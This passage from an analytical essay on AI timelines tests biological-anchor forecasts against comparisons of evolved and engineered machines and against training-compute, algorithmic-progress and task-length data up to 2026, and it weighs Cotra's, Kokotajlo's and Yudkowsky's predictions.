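The gap between evolved and engineered machines varies across the comparisons in this section. Fat stores 50 times as much energy per kilogram as a battery, while a network cable carries signals with less than a thousandth of a nerve's delay. The relative performance of the two kinds of machine therefore differs by a factor of at least 50,000 between these measures, and both measures come from the same study of the same kind of machine.

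A defender could fairly object that nobody should mix such different measures, and that Cotra cared mainly about energy. On energy the gaps are much more alike:

| Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flying, with the wind uncounted | Albatross and 747-400 | Nature leads by about 4 |
| Flying | Monarch butterfly and 747-400 | Engineers lead by about 3 |
| Walking on a smooth track | Person and Ranger | Engineers lead by about 2 |
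| Turning stored energy into movement | Muscle fibre and electric motor | Engineers lead by about 3 |
| Turning sunlight into fuel | Plants or algae and solar cells with water-splitting | Engineers lead by 3 to 10 |

These gaps all fall within a factor of about 40, which is consistent enough for a forecast in orders of magnitude. But they cluster near parity, usually with engineers slightly ahead, whereas Christiano found engineers 10 to 1,000 times behind. The table isn't a fair sample, because researchers chose these cases for other reasons and two of them leave out the losses in making and storing the electricity. If it were, Cotra's penalty of ten would be too high and her dates somewhat late. The disagreement supports Shah's complaint, because choosing different cases and boundaries can change the gaps by a factor of 100 or more.

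The gaps in energy efficiency may also be small because no motor can be more than 100% efficient. Muscle is about 30% efficient, so even a perfect motor could be only about three times as efficient. No similar limit is known to keep the computation that an AI needs close to the brain's.

The flight data also provide the test over time that Shah asked for. On mass times distance per unit of energy, the albatross beat the Flyer of 1903 by a factor of about 50, the Vimy of 1917 by 13, the Mustang of 1940 by 6 and the 747-400 of 1988 by less than 4. The gap closed quickly at first and then slowly. Even within one field, engineers improve some measures faster than others. Over roughly the last fifty years, the price of solar panels fell more than a hundredfold, while their efficiency increased only a few-fold.

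Some of this evidence is compatible with Shah's theory. The theory applies only when evolution and engineers are both far from the best possible design, and the force of motors and the efficiency of flight both seem to be close to physical limits. Evolution and engineers get the same results there because the same mechanics constrain them, so we can infer little about their optimisation power from the agreement. The theory also doesn't cover measures that evolution wasn't selecting for, such as the slenderness of a songbird's wing.

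Running is a better test because natural selection has favoured fast, sturdy runners, roboticists have tried to build them, and neither is obviously near a limit. The results count against the simplest form of the theory. Evolution has searched much longer than engineers have, but while animals run much better than robots, their individual parts are often no better than engineered ones. This may be partly because industry improved motors, batteries and carbon fibre for other products, so engineers had put far more effort into the parts than into running robots. The theory can account for this if optimisation power means the effort spent on each problem, but then the gap is no longer constant, and forecasters have to estimate the effort separately for each field.

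The difference between parts and whole machines also suggests that engineers may do best when they can measure and improve each part separately, and evolution when only the performance of the whole counts. It isn't obvious which case AI resembles. Developers train a neural network by adjusting all its parameters together according to how well the whole network performs, rather than assembling its abilities part by part. This is closer to evolution's method than to a roboticist's. If that is the relevant similarity, walking robots are a worse guide to AI than they first appear.

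A proper test would need many more tasks, chosen before anyone knew the results. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) proposed one, with more than thirty candidate tasks, including jumping, pumping blood, detecting sound and sticking to surfaces. For each task, the researchers planned to find how long engineers took to reach half of nature's performance, match it and then double it. They also planned to ask how similar the first successful machine was to its natural counterpart, and whether it used more energy or mass. The answers would test both the constant-gap claim and Kokotajlo's hope that flight is typical, but the project's page reports no results.

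## Observation: AI progress since 2020 as a test of the comparison

AI progress since Kokotajlo published his essay in January 2021 provides some evidence about the comparison. If flight is a good precedent, his optimist Shorty should be right that transformative AI arrives within a few years of the HBHL milestone, with developers working out the remaining details on the way. Testing this prediction requires a date for the milestone, which Kokotajlo deliberately didn't give. He left "size" and "training time" vague, and said he could be persuaded that the milestone was further off than it seemed.

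### When developers reached the milestone

Cotra's figures for the brain's rate and the length of childhood give the simplest estimate:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting 18 years of childhood instead of Cotra's 32 lowers the total computation by less than half. The brain's rate of computation matters much more, because nobody knows it to within a factor of a thousand.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, reached his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second by allowing 1 to 100 operations for each of the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals that cross the brain's synapses every second. Scaling up from neural networks that imitate the retina gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, which he treats as weak evidence that his range is too low. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and gives a less than 10% chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹. He compares the exercise to counting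 the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for a new one but not the minimum. He warns that the right software may be very hard to create.

| Brain's rate (FLOP per second) | HBHL milestone (FLOP) | When training runs passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | Before 2020 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | By May 2022 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | February 2025 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | About 2030, if growth continues |

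The 2022 date comes from Google's language model PaLM, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3. The last row is extrapolated from the rate at which Epoch AI says training compute for the largest language models has grown since 2020, about fivefold a year.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, easily passed the central milestone. Its training took about as much computation as that of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 16 lifetimes of brain processing. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. A year later, this was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI, although developers may have used more computation to train newer models.

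Nobody has reported training a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Developers have instead used their compute to train smaller networks on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But Shorty's milestone only requires that developers could afford to train a brain-sized network, and by this calculation they could.

Uncertainty about the brain's computing rate changes the date of the milestone surprisingly little. When compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold error in that rate moves the date by only 1.4 years, and Carlsmith's whole range, a factor of 10,000, covers about six years. Engines improved slowly, so a fourfold uncertainty about bird muscle moved the date of muscle parity by more than thirty years. A very inaccurate biological anchor can therefore still give a usable date for the milestone when the technology improves quickly, though it doesn't help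 predict how long the remaining details will take.

Yudkowsky's comparison with watts gives a very different answer. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A 20-watt brain uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours in 32 years, so the training took as much energy as 55,000 brains use in that time. At the central estimate of the brain's computing speed, the computers used about 110 times as much energy per operation as a brain. That falls within Christiano's range of 10 to 1,000, though the gaps in flight and walking were much smaller.

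### What followed the milestone

Alexander's *Biological Anchors* argued in 2022 that if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough for human-level AI, OpenAI should have reached it by accident while making a prototype of GPT-4. GPT-4 was impressive but not human-level in that sense. One commenter called it a "proto-AGI" because it had used roughly a human lifetime's compute and had a wider range of knowledge and skills than any single person.

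Many of the capabilities people expected followed. In July 2020 Cotra described how a developer might automate customer service calls by training a model on internet text, fine-tuning it on call transcripts, and continuing to improve it with people's ratings of its answers. Developers later built general chatbots in much the same way. Cotra expected such models to automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work people do, including routine programming and research assistance. Language models now do a lot of both. In 2025 AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

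Models can also complete longer tasks than before. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In its May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that length was at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks.

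None of this shows that transformative AI has arrived. The world economy is still growing at around 3% a year, about a tenth of the rate that Cotra's definition calls for. The growth figures aren't conclusive, because her definition concerns what the software would do if people used it everywhere it was profitable, and businesses adopt new tools slowly. But a model that fails half the time on a few days' work probably couldn't speed up growth tenfold even if every business used it.

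Shorty's forecast has failed if the brain performs 10¹³ FLOP per second, since developers passed that milestone more than six years ago. At the central rate, they passed it over four years ago, which is near the limit of "a few years". At 10¹⁷, they passed it less than two years ago, so the forecast could still be right. Kokotajlo also allowed for later attempts with larger networks, which makes the forecast harder to refute. A gap of four years is not yet unusual compared with flight, where as many as thirty-five years passed between muscle parity and the Wrights, depending on the bird.

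### Cotra's inputs

Cotra's forecast is easier to check because she gave numbers for each part. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed those numbers in 2026 with the help of a report card by John Crox. Crox had used Epoch AI data for 2020–25 and projections of what companies plan to do to assess a 2023 model by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson, which adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra's forecast.

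| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Crox, from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6× | 10.7× |

(The 2.8 is the expected total divided by the expected gain from algorithms. Crox's 3.6 is lower than the fivefold growth in the largest language models, partly because he includes projections.)

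Cotra forecast spending well. She expected a training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records expected the most expensive run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra and Davidson were also close on the price of computation. Both left out the growing length of training runs, which explains some of the difference in the first row.

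Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error in the growth of effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Over five years, effective compute grows 600-fold at 3.6 times a year and 140,000-fold at 10.7 times a year. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study in which researchers retrained image-recognition programs dating from 2012 to 2019 until each one matched AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The compute required fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built.

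That adjustment explains only part of the gap. Halving every 16 months is a gain of about 1.7 times a year, so the study's unadjusted figure would still have left her well below 3.0. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent rate varies by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where most of the simple improvements have already been made, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task. That spread is also a reason for caution in using the 3.0 figure.

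The rate of algorithmic progress also determines which anchors developers have already passed, because Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year for five years, Grok 4's compute was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is well past the lifetime anchor of 10²⁸ FLOP and about a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor. At Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold a year, it was equivalent to only about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is below every anchor.

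Continuing from there at 10.7 times a year, developers would reach her medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10³⁴, around the end of 2030. Crox also gets 2030 when he puts Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model. But Cotra capped algorithmic progress, and for the medium horizon she allowed a total gain of only a thousandfold by 2100. At threefold a year, developers would reach that limit in a little over six years, or by about now. The 2030 date therefore assumes that algorithms can improve much more than she thought.

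Alexander thinks the choice of anchors matters less than the growth rates. He finds the medium-horizon anchor the most plausible, and says that using it alone hardly changes Cotra's date because the high and low anchors cancel out. A critic replied that absurd estimates do harm even when they cancel out, just as a government would reasonably doubt the rest of an economist's forecast if it included small chances of the Second Coming and of friendly aliens. This is a fair complaint about Cotra's method, but the medium-horizon estimate doesn't depend on the evolution anchor, and people can judge it separately.

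### Algorithms as wings, scaling laws as the power formula

Effective compute resembles the power formula for aircraft. A better algorithm reduces the training compute needed by some factor, just as a better wing or propeller reduces the engine power needed. By Crox's figures, algorithms contributed nearly as much as compute to each year's growth, so Shorty's two key variables, size and training time, leave out almost half of that growth. Some of the algorithms' contribution may still depend on compute, since researchers need it to test new algorithms.

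However, algorithms have improved much faster than aircraft did. The combined efficiency of wing and propeller rose about fourfold in the 76 years between the Flyer and the Gossamer Albatross. At threefold a year, algorithms improve that much in about 15 months. They also have no known limit like the one that keeps the best gliders to a lift-to-drag ratio of about 70.

An algorithm's efficiency is also harder to predict than a wing's. The Wrights could measure the lift and drag of a model wing and work out how a full-size one would perform. AI researchers can measure how much less compute a new algorithm needs for an old task, but they don't know whether it will save as much on a transformative one. In Yudkowsky's terms, people can now plot part of K, the state of knowledge, but they still have to guess R, the compute that AGI requires.

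Scaling laws are the nearest thing AI has to the power formula, because both let engineers calculate something useful before they build. These equations, fitted to experimental results, predict how a model's errors fall as developers increase its size, data and compute. They have mostly held since 2020, which counts in favor of people who expected steady returns from larger models.

The power formula gives the minimum power an aircraft needs to stay up. A scaling law can forecast how well a model will predict the next word, but nobody knows how good those predictions must be before the model can run a company. Cotra had to fill this gap with guesses about the horizon length.

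Scaling laws for training also leave out the compute a model uses while answering. Around 2024 developers began training models to work through a problem at length before replying, and Astral Codex Ten notes that the growth in task length sped up around then. Alexander doesn't consider this kind of training a new paradigm. A critic objected that it was just the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. The critic argued that progress got faster even though GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Another commenter replied that long reasoning gave developers about two years of progress almost free, but that using much more of it soon costs more than hiring people.

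If long reasoning is AI's equivalent of the Wrights' control system, developers found it quickly and with plenty of compute available, as Shorty would expect. Long reasoning could also be one of several such ideas AI needs, and a graph of training compute wouldn't show how many are left.

### The argument over who was right

In December 2025 Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy had promoted and funded work based on bad timelines, and he gave Cotra's forecast as his main example. He considered his 2021 dialogue "clearly correct in retrospect". He summarized his reply to Cotra this way: neither of them knew the date, but if she insisted on knowing in which direction her forecast was wrong, it was too late.

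Several people disagreed. One wasn't sure that Cotra's dates looked worse in hindsight than Yudkowsky's own. In 2017 Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by January 2030. Just after ChatGPT came out in 2022, he guessed that scaling it up would not produce AGI and that AGI would take surprisingly long from that point. Another participant recalled asking eight people in 2017, many of them well-known staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for their forecast dates. Their median estimate was 2034, so Cotra's forecast didn't represent everyone Yudkowsky was criticising.

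Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the direction of Cotra's error, judging by what most forecasters now expect. He was less accurate about the reasons, since he had suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3 and that AGI would come from a new paradigm. Astral Codex Ten credits him with a broader argument, that AI would arrive before the 2050s either because deep learning worked quickly or because researchers found something better in the meantime.

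All these verdicts are premature, though, because AGI has not arrived. Yudkowsky and Alexander are comparing a 2020 forecast with forecasts from 2025 and 2026. If transformative AI comes in 2045, Cotra will have been closer than most of her critics, and one of the replies made the same point about people who now expect it by 2027.

Kokotajlo remembers going through Cotra's spreadsheet when it came out, changing each input to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why Kokotajlo didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had earlier criticised Cotra for using single values instead of ranges for the growth of algorithms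 and the price of compute. With ranges, readers could have seen how much the date depended on those inputs, and Cotra would probably have given more than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now favour.

Kokotajlo's present forecasts rely much less on the brain. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people in that year. One of his colleagues called 2027 roughly the most likely single year and said the scenario was never a confident prediction. His team expects AI to seriously speed up its own development once it can handle tasks that take a person between a few weeks and a few months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) estimated that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Starting from 16 working hours in March 2026, that trend would reach two working weeks around the beginning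 of 2027 and three months around the end of that year. Alexander cautions that the team's weeks and months may not match those on METR's graph, where a model counts as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time.
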